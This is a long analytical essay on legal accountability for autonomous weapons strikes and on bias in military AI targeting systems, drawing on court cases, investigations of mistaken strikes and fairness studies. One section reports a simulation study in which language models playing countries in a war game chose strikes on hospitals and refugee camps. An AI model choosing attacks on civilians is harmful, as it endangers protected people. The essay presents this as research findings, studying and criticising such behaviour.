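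A second defence comes from the rule that bars combat claims against the government, which lower courts extended to contractors. In 1992 a federal appeals court used it to dismiss a suit by relatives of people who died on the Iranian airliner. They had sued the US government and companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system. The court reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of care to the people the military directs force against. Passengers on the bus would be in much the same position.

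On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed these protections in *Hencely v. Fluor* (summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat*, 2026). Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was injured in a suicide bombing at a base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for the contractor Fluor, and Hencely alleged that the company had failed to supervise the bomber as the military required. Some lower courts had blocked any such claim if the contractor was "integrated into combatant activities over which the military retains command authority" (quoted in Bracewell, 2026). The Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three, so only conduct that the government ordered or authorised is now protected.

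How much this helps the families depends on what went wrong. If the Pentagon had approved an error rate of one in 1,000 and the software met it, the company delivered what the government asked for, and *Boyle* would probably protect the company. If the company had sent out an untested update that raised the rate to one in 200, it broke its instructions, and *Hencely* may allow the families to sue. But Hencely's suit concerned a failure of supervision, so it is uncertain how judges would apply the ruling to weapon software or to foreign civilians in a war zone.

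The families would also find it hard to show which of these had happened. Over 360 vehicles, the approved software, which errs once in 1,000, has a 30 per cent chance of a wrongful attack, and the defective version, which errs once in 200, has an 84 per cent chance. The destruction of one bus is weak evidence of a defect because it is less than three times as likely with the defective version as with the approved one. The families would need the company's test data and update history. Justice Alito warned in dissent that suits like Hencely's could force the disclosure of sensitive combat documents, but obtaining such disclosure would be one of the families' main reasons to sue.

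Congress could still block such lawsuits against contractors. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including a law that overrides *Hencely* and one that protects only contractors who followed specific government directions.

### Military discipline

Military discipline is the most likely way to hold an individual to account in the bus case, because it does not always require intent. Under American military law, for example, someone commits dereliction of duty by neglecting a duty they knew about or should have known about. A court martial can also convict someone of killing through culpable negligence. Commanders can impose lesser measures, such as a reprimand or removal from command, without a trial.

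The captain would be held accountable if standing orders required a check of civilian traffic before each launch and the captain skipped it. If no order required a check, the captain did nothing the army had forbidden. The colonel could say that headquarters had approved the weapon for open farmland, and headquarters could point to the trial report. An inquiry might well conclude that everyone followed a bad procedure.

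The army also investigates itself, and it may not want to admit a fault in a weapon it has just bought in large numbers. The victims' families have no right to take part in the investigation or, in many cases, to learn the result.

### What happened after human errors

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to a US Central Command investigation published in April 2016, the crew was looking for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had taken off without a full briefing, and its data link failed. When the coordinates led the crew to an open field, they chose the nearby building that best matched a spoken description.

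The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of war, but decided this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. Some received reprimands and others lost their posts, but none faced criminal charges. The families of the dead received about $6,000 each.

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts had watched him drive around the city for about eight hours and mistaken him for an Islamic State bomber. The Pentagon defended the strike until *The New York Times* showed that the victims were civilians. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law, and in December 2021 the Pentagon decided to punish no one.

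The deadliest recent case is the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Just Security explains that the Revolutionary Guards' navy used other buildings on the same block, and that those buildings were lawful targets. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported in September that Tomahawk missiles hit the school twice and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. The second missile struck the upper floor, where children had gone after the first hit. The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact".

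That finding rules out a stray missile, but people can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. A preliminary American inquiry reportedly blamed outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called this a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about it.

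The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot prosecute anyone. If CNN's sources are right, the people who dismissed the alerts may have been reckless. Recklessness would meet the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, but probably not the ICC's reading of Article 30.

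It is not established whether AI contributed to the choice of the school. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven system helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems had largely performed as programmed. The pace may have discouraged checking, but it does not excuse the failure to check. If rechecking a target took an analyst one hour, 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts could have rechecked the first day's 1,000 targets in one day.

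### Whether autonomy creates the gap

People made the final targeting decisions in the Kunduz and Kabul attacks, and nobody went to prison. The law of war mostly reserves criminal punishment for people who intend harm or are certain it will result, and most mistaken attacks involve neither. So the gap in legal accountability, unlike the responsibility gap that philosophers describe, exists even without autonomous weapons.

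Autonomy does widen the accountability gap in the bus case. The Kunduz investigators could ask the crew what they saw and why they chose that building, and the military could discipline them for choosing badly. Nobody saw the bus before it exploded, so investigators can examine only earlier, more general human acts, such as setting the search area, accepting the trials and installing the software. They may also be unable to establish what the munition detected, because its camera is gone.

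Autonomy could help a prosecutor in one respect, because a measured error rate is evidence that the people who relied on it knew the risk. The captain in the bus case had such a figure for the munition, whereas no commander receives a report predicting that a gunship crew will misidentify one building in 1,000. Senior officers could therefore be easier to hold to account than they were in 2015 if their army keeps good records of its tests, but they would be harder to hold to account if it does not test or does not pass the results on.

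### The moral crumple zone

When investigators do find someone to blame, it may be the wrong person. Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. This can happen even if that person had very little control. The title compares the person to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

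In one well-known case, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018. American accident investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, but the company had designed the job, which was to watch a car that almost never required the driver to intervene.

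Something similar may have happened after an Iranian air-defence unit mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile in January 2020 and killed all 176 people on board. A court in Tehran sentenced the unit's commander to 13 years in prison and nine others to between one and three years. Relatives of the victims rejected the trial, saying it shielded senior officials.

In the bus case, the sergeant is the most vulnerable to blame, having launched the munition, holding the lowest rank and being the easiest to portray as careless. But the sergeant never saw the trial report and did not choose the area. A fair inquiry would establish what each person knew, what they could have changed and whether they had the authority to refuse. By those criteria, the colonel bears more responsibility than the captain, and the captain more than the sergeant.

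### Naming people and keeping records

One proposed remedy is to name a responsible person at each stage of a weapon's life. Each person should sign a claim that someone can later check. A test director might certify that version 4.2 of the software makes at most one error per 1,000 vehicles by day. A staff officer would certify how many civilian vehicles use the roads in the search area, and the captain would certify that the mission stays within the tested conditions. If the munition hit the bus at dusk and nobody had tested it at dusk, the captain's claim was false.

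Reed similarly argues that no accountability on the battlefield can compensate for bad decisions at the design stage, so people at that stage must answer for their part too. The weakness of the remedy is that a wrong strike can occur even when every signed claim was true. Investigators would then trace the signatures to people who did their jobs, and the temptation to blame one of them anyway could be strong. An army also has to be able to hold signatories to account after they leave, since the test director may have joined a manufacturer by the time a strike goes wrong.

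Signatures are of little use if the army can alter the documents later. A hash chain can guard against this. A program turns each record into a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes completely if the record changes. Each new record contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old record breaks every link after it. The army could still rewrite the entire chain, unless it regularly deposits the latest hash with an outside body, such as a court. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, so the army can keep the records secret until an inquiry demands them.

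For the bus, the chain could hold the launch order, the search area, the software version and the trial report, which all exist before the munition takes off. The decisive image is harder to save. The munition could transmit its last few pictures and its classification of the target before impact, but jamming may block them. A second drone could film the attack, but an army may not accept that cost for every launch.

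A hash chain proves that nobody changed a record after it was deposited, but an officer could have entered a false traffic estimate or left information out. Records would still have helped in a case like Minab. If the targeting software logs each alert and the account that dismissed it, investigators can identify the person who dismissed an alert and ask who told them to hurry. Reed calls the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a proper authority "forensic accountability", and considers it unreliable at present because states apply it unevenly.

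### Mandatory investigations

States already have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes, but they can often treat a mistaken strike as no reason to suspect one. A stricter rule would require an investigation whenever credible evidence, including evidence from outside the army, suggests that an autonomous weapon has killed civilians.

The aftermath of Minab shows why a duty to investigate is not enough. The US military opened a formal investigation in March, which officials expected to take months and to include interviews with planners and commanders (Michigan Public, 2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report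 Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's account that the investigation report was nearly finished and that Hegseth's advisers were holding it back until at least 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

The UN mission published its findings in less than seven months. YAC News reported that it interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, videos and munitions analysis. Outsiders can therefore establish what hit a building and roughly when. They can seldom find out who dismissed a warning or what the software displayed, and individual accountability depends on those facts.

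A useful rule for investigating a suspected unlawful attack would set a deadline, assign the inquiry to people outside the responsible chain of command, and require publication of at least the main findings. It would also require the military to preserve records from the first credible report. Armies will object that publication could reveal how to defeat a weapon, which is a reason to withhold some technical details but little reason to withhold whether anyone checked the target's location on a map.

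### Payment without fault

Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that a state should be liable for the harm when an autonomous weapon it used does something that looks like a war crime, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Domestic law has both crimes, which it punishes, and torts, for which it makes people pay for the harm they cause. Crootof argued that war needs both.

Under the strictest form of liability without fault, the bus passengers' families would not have to prove that the army neglected any precaution. They would have to show only whose munition it was and what they had lost. A similar rule exists for spacecraft under a 1972 treaty, which requires a state to pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million,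 about half of what Canada had claimed.

Such a rule could also change how armies use the weapons. Suppose a wrongful attack costs the state $1 million on average. The expected cost of the search over 90 square kilometres would then be about $300,000 per launch. If the captain had confined the same munition to six square kilometres and 30 minutes, as in the earlier example, the expected cost would be about $6,000. A finance ministry would have reason to ask for the smaller search just to save money.

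Critics can object that a rich country would simply pay and carry on. Payment also leaves families without an explanation, unless the claims procedure forces the army to disclose its records. It would also be odd to compensate one family because a machine chose the target, but not its neighbours because a pilot did. In 2022, Crootof answered this last objection by proposing that states pay for civilian harm in war generally, whether or not the attack was lawful.

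The greatest difficulty is getting states to agree. Those that launch the most munitions would pay the most, and they can block the rule in Geneva. A government could start with a national scheme, paying fixed sums for deaths its autonomous weapons cause. The sums would need to be much larger than the $6,000 paid in Kunduz to affect anyone's decisions.

### A crime of reckless release

The bus case suggests a more direct change to criminal law. Parliaments could make it an offence to release an autonomous weapon while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that it will attack civilians. They could do this without a treaty. The offence could carry a lighter sentence than intentional killing, which would answer the complaint that it treats careless officers as murderers.

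A prosecutor would have to prove that the captain knew the error rate and roughly how many vehicles the munition would pass, then show that the risk was unjustified. The strongest evidence would be that a search of six square kilometres would have found the same targets at a risk of 0.6 per cent. If the enemy's vehicles could have been anywhere in the 90 square kilometres and were about to overrun a town, the captain might have a good defence.

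An officer who never reads the trial report lacks the awareness that the offence requires, so a badly written law would give officers a reason to leave the report unread. Legislators could avoid this by making it a separate offence to launch without reading the report or when no report exists. The law would also need to cover the people who set the policy. Otherwise captains would be prosecuted, while the colonel whose orders made 30 wrongful attacks out of 100 launches predictable would receive only a reprimand.

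Armies may worry that officers who fear prosecution will hesitate, and that their own soldiers will die as a result. Artillery officers also take risks with civilians, and the law accepts many of those risks. A recklessness standard can allow for them because it applies only to unjustified risks. The more serious concern is that national prosecutors might not use it. American military law already had offences based on negligence at the time of the attacks in Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021, yet nobody faced a court martial for either.

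### What would settle the matter

A first prosecution would do the most to clarify individual guilt. The court would have to decide whether an officer is reckless to launch a weapon with a known error rate, whether the court may add up the risk over many launches, and whether recklessness is enough to convict. A case could come from the drone deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, but investigators would first have to identify who sent the drone, and the accused would probably be in Russia. An acquittal would also help if the judges explained which element of the crime was missing.

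A treaty could settle what mental state makes someone guilty without waiting for a trial. The UN draft requires states to ensure individual accountability but does not specify that mental state. If no state objects, the Geneva expert group could add a duty to criminalise reckless release and a deadline for investigations when it meets in 2027 and 2028.

Compensation could come sooner. Since 2024, the Council of Europe has run a register where people can record damage from Russia's war against Ukraine. If a claims body pays for deaths caused by autonomous drones on the same terms as other deaths, claimants will not need to prove how the weapon chose its target. This would settle who pays without establishing who was to blame.

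Armies could use their own records to test whether autonomy makes people harder to hold to account. They would need to count confirmed strikes on civilians by autonomous and by piloted weapons, and report for each group how often an investigation identified a cause, how often someone faced discipline or trial, and what rank that person held. If investigations of autonomous strikes identified a cause less often, or more often led to punishment only for low-ranking personnel, that would be evidence for the prohibitionists' complaint.

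## Whether bias can be found and reduced before deployment

The munition in the bus case mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. That average could hide a much higher rate for one type of rural bus, just as the average in the earlier example hid the danger to people in pickup trucks. Engineers can look for such a pattern before deployment only if they have data on the people affected and know the right answer in each case, and both are scarce in war.

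### How bias gets into a targeting system

In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) write that bias can come from the society that produced the data, developers' choices, or use in a setting the developers did not plan for.

Training data may leave out people and places. If most of the religious buildings in the data are Western churches, software meant to recognise protected buildings may miss places of worship elsewhere. Accurate records can mislead too. An army that has watched one valley more closely than others will have found more fighters there, and software trained on its records may flag everyone there as suspicious. Deleting people's ethnicity from the data does not reliably prevent this, because the software can pick up the same pattern from other details, such as where they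 live.

Software may also misclassify a minority even when the data includes it. *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, a post on the ICRC's blog, describes a Google demonstration in which people drew shoes. Most drew trainers or plain shoes, and the software then classified high heels as "not shoes". Engineers who aim for the highest overall accuracy gain little by correcting errors on a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data.

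Labels are a more serious problem. Someone has to mark each training example as "fighter" or "civilian", and when the enemy wears no uniform, that person relies on indirect signs. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 SIPRI report that drew on a workshop with 15 experts, discusses two such signs: using prepaid phone cards and moving in groups with weapons. But migrant workers may also use prepaid cards, as Bruun and Bo of SIPRI point out, and in some places men carry rifles to hunt or celebrate.

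Armies treated men of a certain age in certain places as fighters long before they had AI. *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (Acheson, 2025) cites American "signature strikes", in which drones attacked people because of how they behaved, without substantial intelligence on who they were. If an army labels every man of military age who dies in a strike as a fighter, its test data will contain the same assumption as its training data. Software that flags all such men would then pass the test almost perfectly. Acheson, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, also warns that a government could deliberately build in such a rule. SIPRI's definition covers only unintended bias, but an ordinary accuracy test would miss deliberate bias for the same reason.

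Design choices can also exclude people. Participants in SIPRI's workshop considered a hypothetical loitering munition that attacks people unless it detects arms raised above the head. People in other cultures surrender differently, and someone with an injured shoulder may be unable to raise both arms. Developers also have few images of real surrenders to learn from. The participants broadly agreed that an army could not lawfully use such a weapon against people unless the designers had accounted for local ways of surrendering.

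Finally, militaries may use software in settings its developers never planned for. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, a 2025 survey of the field, reports that one leading object detector lost 50 per cent of its performance, and another 30 per cent, on aerial images instead of the ground-level photographs researchers usually test them on, partly because people look tiny from the air. Data collected before a war can also under-represent people with disabilities. SIPRI cites evidence that their share of the population can rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict.

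### Civilians mistaken for fighters, and civilians nobody counted

Biased software may mistake a civilian, such as a hunter, for a fighter. People with disabilities face this risk too, because software that looks for hostile behaviour may misread a deaf man who does not respond to a warning, or someone who shouts because of a mental illness.

The software may also fail to detect civilians. Suppose a decision-support system counts six people in a courtyard beside a target but misses two others in wheelchairs. The commander then weighs six lives instead of eight, even though nobody mistook the wheelchair users for fighters. Software that estimates the number of civilians from phone signals can similarly miss people too poor to own a phone.

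The wheelchair example is realistic because few suitable images exist. When Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau wrote *PMMA* (2026), they knew of no public dataset that showed people using a range of mobility aids outdoors in real conditions. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier set of more than 17,000 images that covers only indoor settings such as hospitals. So Liu and colleagues filmed their own dataset on a single day in a Montréal car park, with graduate students pretending to need wheelchairs, walkers and canes.

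They then trained seven detectors on the pictures. The best scored 49.5 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection across nine categories, but only 14.8 for figures smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels, where another detector reached 46.9. The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of telling nine similar categories apart, which is harder than detecting that a person is there. But people usually look small to a drone's camera, and a war zone is more cluttered than a car park.

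A typical classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) warns that such classifiers can assign high confidence to mobility aids unlike any in their training data. A homemade cart carrying an injured man could therefore be labelled a "motorcycle" with high confidence, and an operator who checks only low-confidence results would miss the error.

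### Two towns

Suppose software uses phone records and drone video to classify the residents of a coastal town and a hill town as fighters or civilians. Each town has 5,000 residents, including 100 fighters, and the software detects 95 per cent of the fighters in both. It wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilians in the coastal town and 8 per cent in the hill town, where many men hunt.

| | Coastal town | Hill town | Both towns |
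|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 190 of 200 |
| Civilians flagged | 98 of 4,900 (2%) | 392 of 4,900 (8%) | 490 of 9,800 (5%) |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 49% | 20% | 28% |
| Residents classified correctly | 97.9% | 92.1% | 95.0% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this software as 95 per cent accurate. That figure does not show that a civilian in the hill town is four times as likely to be flagged as one on the coast. It is also a poor measure of usefulness, because fighters are so rare that software flagging nobody would be 98 per cent accurate.

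Even in the coastal town, more than half of the people on the list are civilians. Bias makes the list worse in the hill town, but removing the bias would not make either list accurate enough to base attacks on. At most, analysts could use the lists to decide where to look next.

In this example engineers could, in principle, make the software equally good in both towns, because fighters make up 2 per cent of each. That changes if the proportions differ. Suppose the hill town has only 20 fighters, and engineers have matched the software's error rates there to those on the coast, so that in both towns it detects 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilians. In the hill town it now flags 19 fighters and about 100 civilians, so only 16 per cent of the people on that town's list are fighters, compared with 49 per cent on the coast.

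The reason is a formula. If p is the proportion of fighters in a town, T the share of fighters detected and F the share of civilians wrongly flagged, then the share of flagged people who are fighters is:

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If T and F are the same in both towns but p differs, the result also differs, unless the software never flags a civilian. To make a flag equally reliable in both towns while still detecting 95 per cent of fighters, engineers would have to cut the hill town's false-positive rate to about 0.4 per cent. Civilians on the coast would then be five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as civilians in the hill town. Alexandra Chouldechova and a team that included Jon Kleinberg independently published proofs of such conflicts in 2016, during a dispute over software that American courts used to predict reoffending.

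An army therefore has to choose what to equalise, and people will disagree about the choice. A resident cares most about the chance of being wrongly flagged, while an officer who receives the list wants to know how many of the names are right. Equality alone is also the wrong goal, since the army could achieve it in the original example by making the software as bad on the coast as in the hills. A better rule would set a maximum false-positive rate and a minimum reliability for the software in every town.

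### What tests of image software have found

The best-known study of uneven performance is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested how accurately commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ classified gender in photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three northern European countries. The ICRC reports that the software was wrong about darker-skinned women in 20.8 to 34.7 per cent of cases, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that it was almost always right about lighter-skinned men.

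The companies improved their software quickly once the results were public. A 2019 follow-up audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. This is evidence that developers can reduce a bias once someone has measured it.

Face recognition, which searches a database for a matching face, is closer to what an army might use to hunt a named person than software that guesses gender from a portrait. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition on a large scale, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reports that false positives differed by orders of magnitude between demographic groups. But NIST (2019) also found that algorithms varied greatly and that the most equitable ones for searching a database were among the most accurate, so buyers do not always have to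 give up accuracy to get fairness.

Finding bias does require checking for it, as British police forces show. In winter 2023 the government commissioned a test of the software that the forces use to search custody photographs. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports false-positive rates of 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people. The rate for black people was thus more than a hundred times the rate for white people, though at a lower setting of the software, according to the AI Incident Database. The Home Office said it had since bought an algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the problem only in late 2025. A large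 bias had therefore persisted in a peacetime system under civilian regulators, years after *Gender Shades*.

For drones, the ability to detect people at all is more relevant. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images, using the researchers' own labels for people's gender and age, with skin-tone labels for one of the four datasets. The share of children the detectors missed was 20.14 per cent higher than the share of adults. The overall gaps for gender and skin tone were only 1.19 and 0.44 per cent, but the detectors missed more women than men at night. The test covered only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so it probably understates how many people a drone would miss.

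Other research is less consistent. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that two studies of face detection reached opposite conclusions about whether software favours women or men, although studies of that task agree that it disadvantages dark-skinned people. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) varied fog and darkness in a driving simulator and found that the effects of skin tone and body size depended on who else was in the scene. A detector that passes a fairness test on European streets may therefore fail one in a Sudanese market, or be unfair to a different group there.

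Skin tone may also matter less from the air than clothing and movement. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) tested software on drone images taken from 9 to 117 metres up. Depending on the test, the software detected a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes between 0 and 7.5 per cent of the time. The study was about search and rescue, but a wounded civilian lying in a field looks much the same from a military drone.

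### Language models that recommend targets

Bias is harder to define for a language model that plans strikes, because military decisions rarely have one right answer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) compared the behavior of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in a simulated air war. In each simulation, a single model played all six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge. Each model played ten simulations in each of three regions, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and only the region changed.

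Llama struck at least one civilian target in 66.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7 per cent. The models averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation respectively, out of a possible 252 actions. Expected harm per strike on civilian and dual-use targets also rose as the simulations went on.

Regional bias was much less clear. The region made no significant difference to strikes on civilian targets. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini ordered 1.82 times as many strikes on dual-use targets in the Middle East and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe, and Llama ordered 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe. Ten simulations per region are too few to rule out a moderate bias. The simulations also did not use real country names, so they could not show whether a model gives less weight to the lives of people of one nationality or religion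 than another.

Drinkall also acknowledges that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and that there was no human comparison. All three models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence of what a current model would do. The finding most likely to last is that results differed far more between models than between regions, so an army's choice of model can matter a great deal.

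A newer experiment, *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), did use real countries. It presented seven open-weight models with 61 imaginary violations of international law, in pairs of prompts that differed only in which country was the attacker and which the victim. The models had to classify the act in law, rate its severity and defend each side. Another AI model then scored how unevenly each pair of answers treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the experiment compared the scores for countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, with those for fictional countries and for uncontroversial pairs such as France and Germany.

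All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. In 22.3 per cent of the contested pairs, Qwen3.5-122B refused to accept that one country could have done what the prompt described, but accepted it for the other. An officer who asked such a model whether a strike was lawful might get a different answer depending on which country carried it out. The differences are modest, however, and the experiment tested the models only in English and did not ask them to choose targets.

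Testing a model only in English may miss bias that appears in other languages. *WarBias* (2026) tested six models for stereotypes about Ukrainian veterans and displaced people. In Ukrainian, four of the six preferred stereotypical sentences about at least one group, but results were mostly balanced when the same sentences were translated into English. A military that checked its intelligence software in English and then used it on intercepted Ukrainian messages could overlook such bias.

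Bias also does not always run in the expected direction. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) reports how models labelled violent events in Nigeria and Cameroon. Google's Gemma mistook 11.25 per cent of battles in Nigeria, and 18.29 per cent in Cameroon, for attacks on civilians, but never made the reverse mistake. This would be the safer error for a targeting system, but the result for one country was a poor guide to the result for the other. Models that specialised in the subject were much closer to balanced between the two mistakes.

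In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts* (2026), researchers asked models to invent Palestinians and Israelis in a wartime setting. One model, Llama, made the Palestinians almost all women and the Israelis almost all men. The researchers suggest that Llama associates women with vulnerable civilians and men with combat. If so, output that seems sympathetic to Palestinians may rest on the assumption that men are fighters, which endangers Palestinian men.

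### Finding and reducing bias, step by step

Developers should start by recording where and when they collected the data, which groups appear in them, who labelled them and by what rule. This catches simple mistakes. For the wheelchair benchmark, for example, researchers removed 75 test images labelled as powered wheelchairs after noticing that the original dataset described the chairs as self-propelled. SIPRI's experts thought operators should also know what the data cover and how the system performed in tests.

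Military data are usually secret, and manufacturers have commercial secrets too. Some officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data. But many military systems build on general-purpose models from private companies, and a defence ministry may be unable to get full records for those models. To get data that represent the hill town properly, the army would also have to film its residents and collect their phone records, which Bruun and Bo see as a threat to privacy.

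Next, testers measure both kinds of error separately for each group and place, and for combinations such as older women at dusk. They can use the method of *Poli-Bias* and change one detail at a time. If the software flags a man with a rifle beside a mosque but not the same man beside a church, the building is affecting the result. Testers also have to keep test images separate from training images. Frames that a drone takes seconds apart are nearly identical, so splitting them between training and testing inflates the software's score on scenes it has already seen.

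The main obstacle to finding bias before deployment is knowing who was really a fighter. Analysts will agree that a photograph shows a tank, but they may label a man as a fighter for the same weak reasons as the software. Testers need better evidence, such as confirmed membership records, but nobody has it for most people in a war zone. Testers may also know which groups to check but lack data on them. For example, an army may have no recordings of a small minority's dialect.

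If the tests reveal a gap, engineers can adjust the threshold, the score above which the software flags someone. Suppose a higher threshold in the hill town cuts the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 8 to 2 per cent, but also cuts the share of fighters detected from 95 to 70 per cent. The list would then contain 70 fighters and 98 civilians, so fighters would make up 42 per cent of it instead of 20 per cent. The army would wrongly flag 294 fewer civilians but miss 25 more fighters.

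Commanders may not accept this trade-off. British police forces faced a milder version of it. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that they successfully lobbied to keep their biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. An army would be under much more pressure to do the same if the fighters its system missed were killing its soldiers. Separate thresholds are also practical only when the software can tell which group a person belongs to, so they could be set for each town a drone flies over but not for deaf people, whom the software can't identify from a distance.

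Engineers can instead try to remove the cause of the bias by retraining the model. They can add pictures of the missing group, or train the model away from a stereotype. *WarBias* tested the second approach with 48 small modifications to its models, and 46 of them reduced the preference for stereotypes on claims the models had not trained on. However, most of the modifications for Ukrainian overcorrected, leaving the models biased the other way. Retraining can therefore reduce bias, but testers have to measure it again after every correction.

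The safest response to missing data is to rule out uses that depend on them. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and let them attack only objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC also recommends. They reason that software is most vulnerable to bias when it has to interpret behaviour, which can vary with customs, religion and age. Identifying a radar doesn't require this. But an army can apply these restrictions only if it knows who is missing from its data, which is difficult when families fleeing the fighting can change a town's population within days.

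The last step is monitoring after release, which civilian systems depend on heavily. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken face-recognition matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of the people arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not. These errors came to light because the people arrested were alive to contest them.

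A strike leaves much less evidence, and according to the ICRC's post, clear information about who the casualties were is rarely available. If an army assumes that everyone it kills was a fighter, it will record no errors in either town. Retraining the software on those records would make matters worse, because 392 of the 487 people labelled as fighters in the hill town were civilians.

The enemy can also change who is at risk by adapting. If fighters start to travel alone in farm vehicles and engineers broaden the profile to include lone drivers, the danger moves from hunters to farmers.

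### What the law requires

The law of war does not mention algorithmic bias, but its rules cover much of the harm. The rule of distinction, for example, requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. If the army has seen the figures for the hill town, it knows that four out of five people on the list are civilians, so attacking someone because of the list alone would plainly be unlawful.

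An army that has seen only the 95 per cent average is a harder case. SIPRI argues that the legality of a biased system's mistakes depends largely on whether the army could or should have foreseen the bias. Breaching the duty to take precautions does not require proof of intent, so a negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough. Testing software separately in two towns before using it in both seems a reasonable step. SIPRI also suggests that the duty arguably extends to the design stage, where relying only on data from Western media could be negligent, but states have not agreed on this.

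Armies must also take "constant care" to spare civilians in their operations. SIPRI argues that this duty requires an army to consider the whole civilian population, including differences in age, gender, ethnicity and disability. On this view, if an army estimates civilian casualties with software that cannot recognise wheelchair users, it breaches its duty if it could have discovered the fault. Bruun and Bo conclude that reducing bias may be a legal obligation.

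Another rule prohibits "adverse distinction", or discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It clearly protects prisoners and others under an army's control, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to choosing targets. If it does, an army would need an objective justification for software that puts one religious group at four times the risk of another. Otherwise, the group's members would still have the same protection as other civilians, but no separate right to equal risk.

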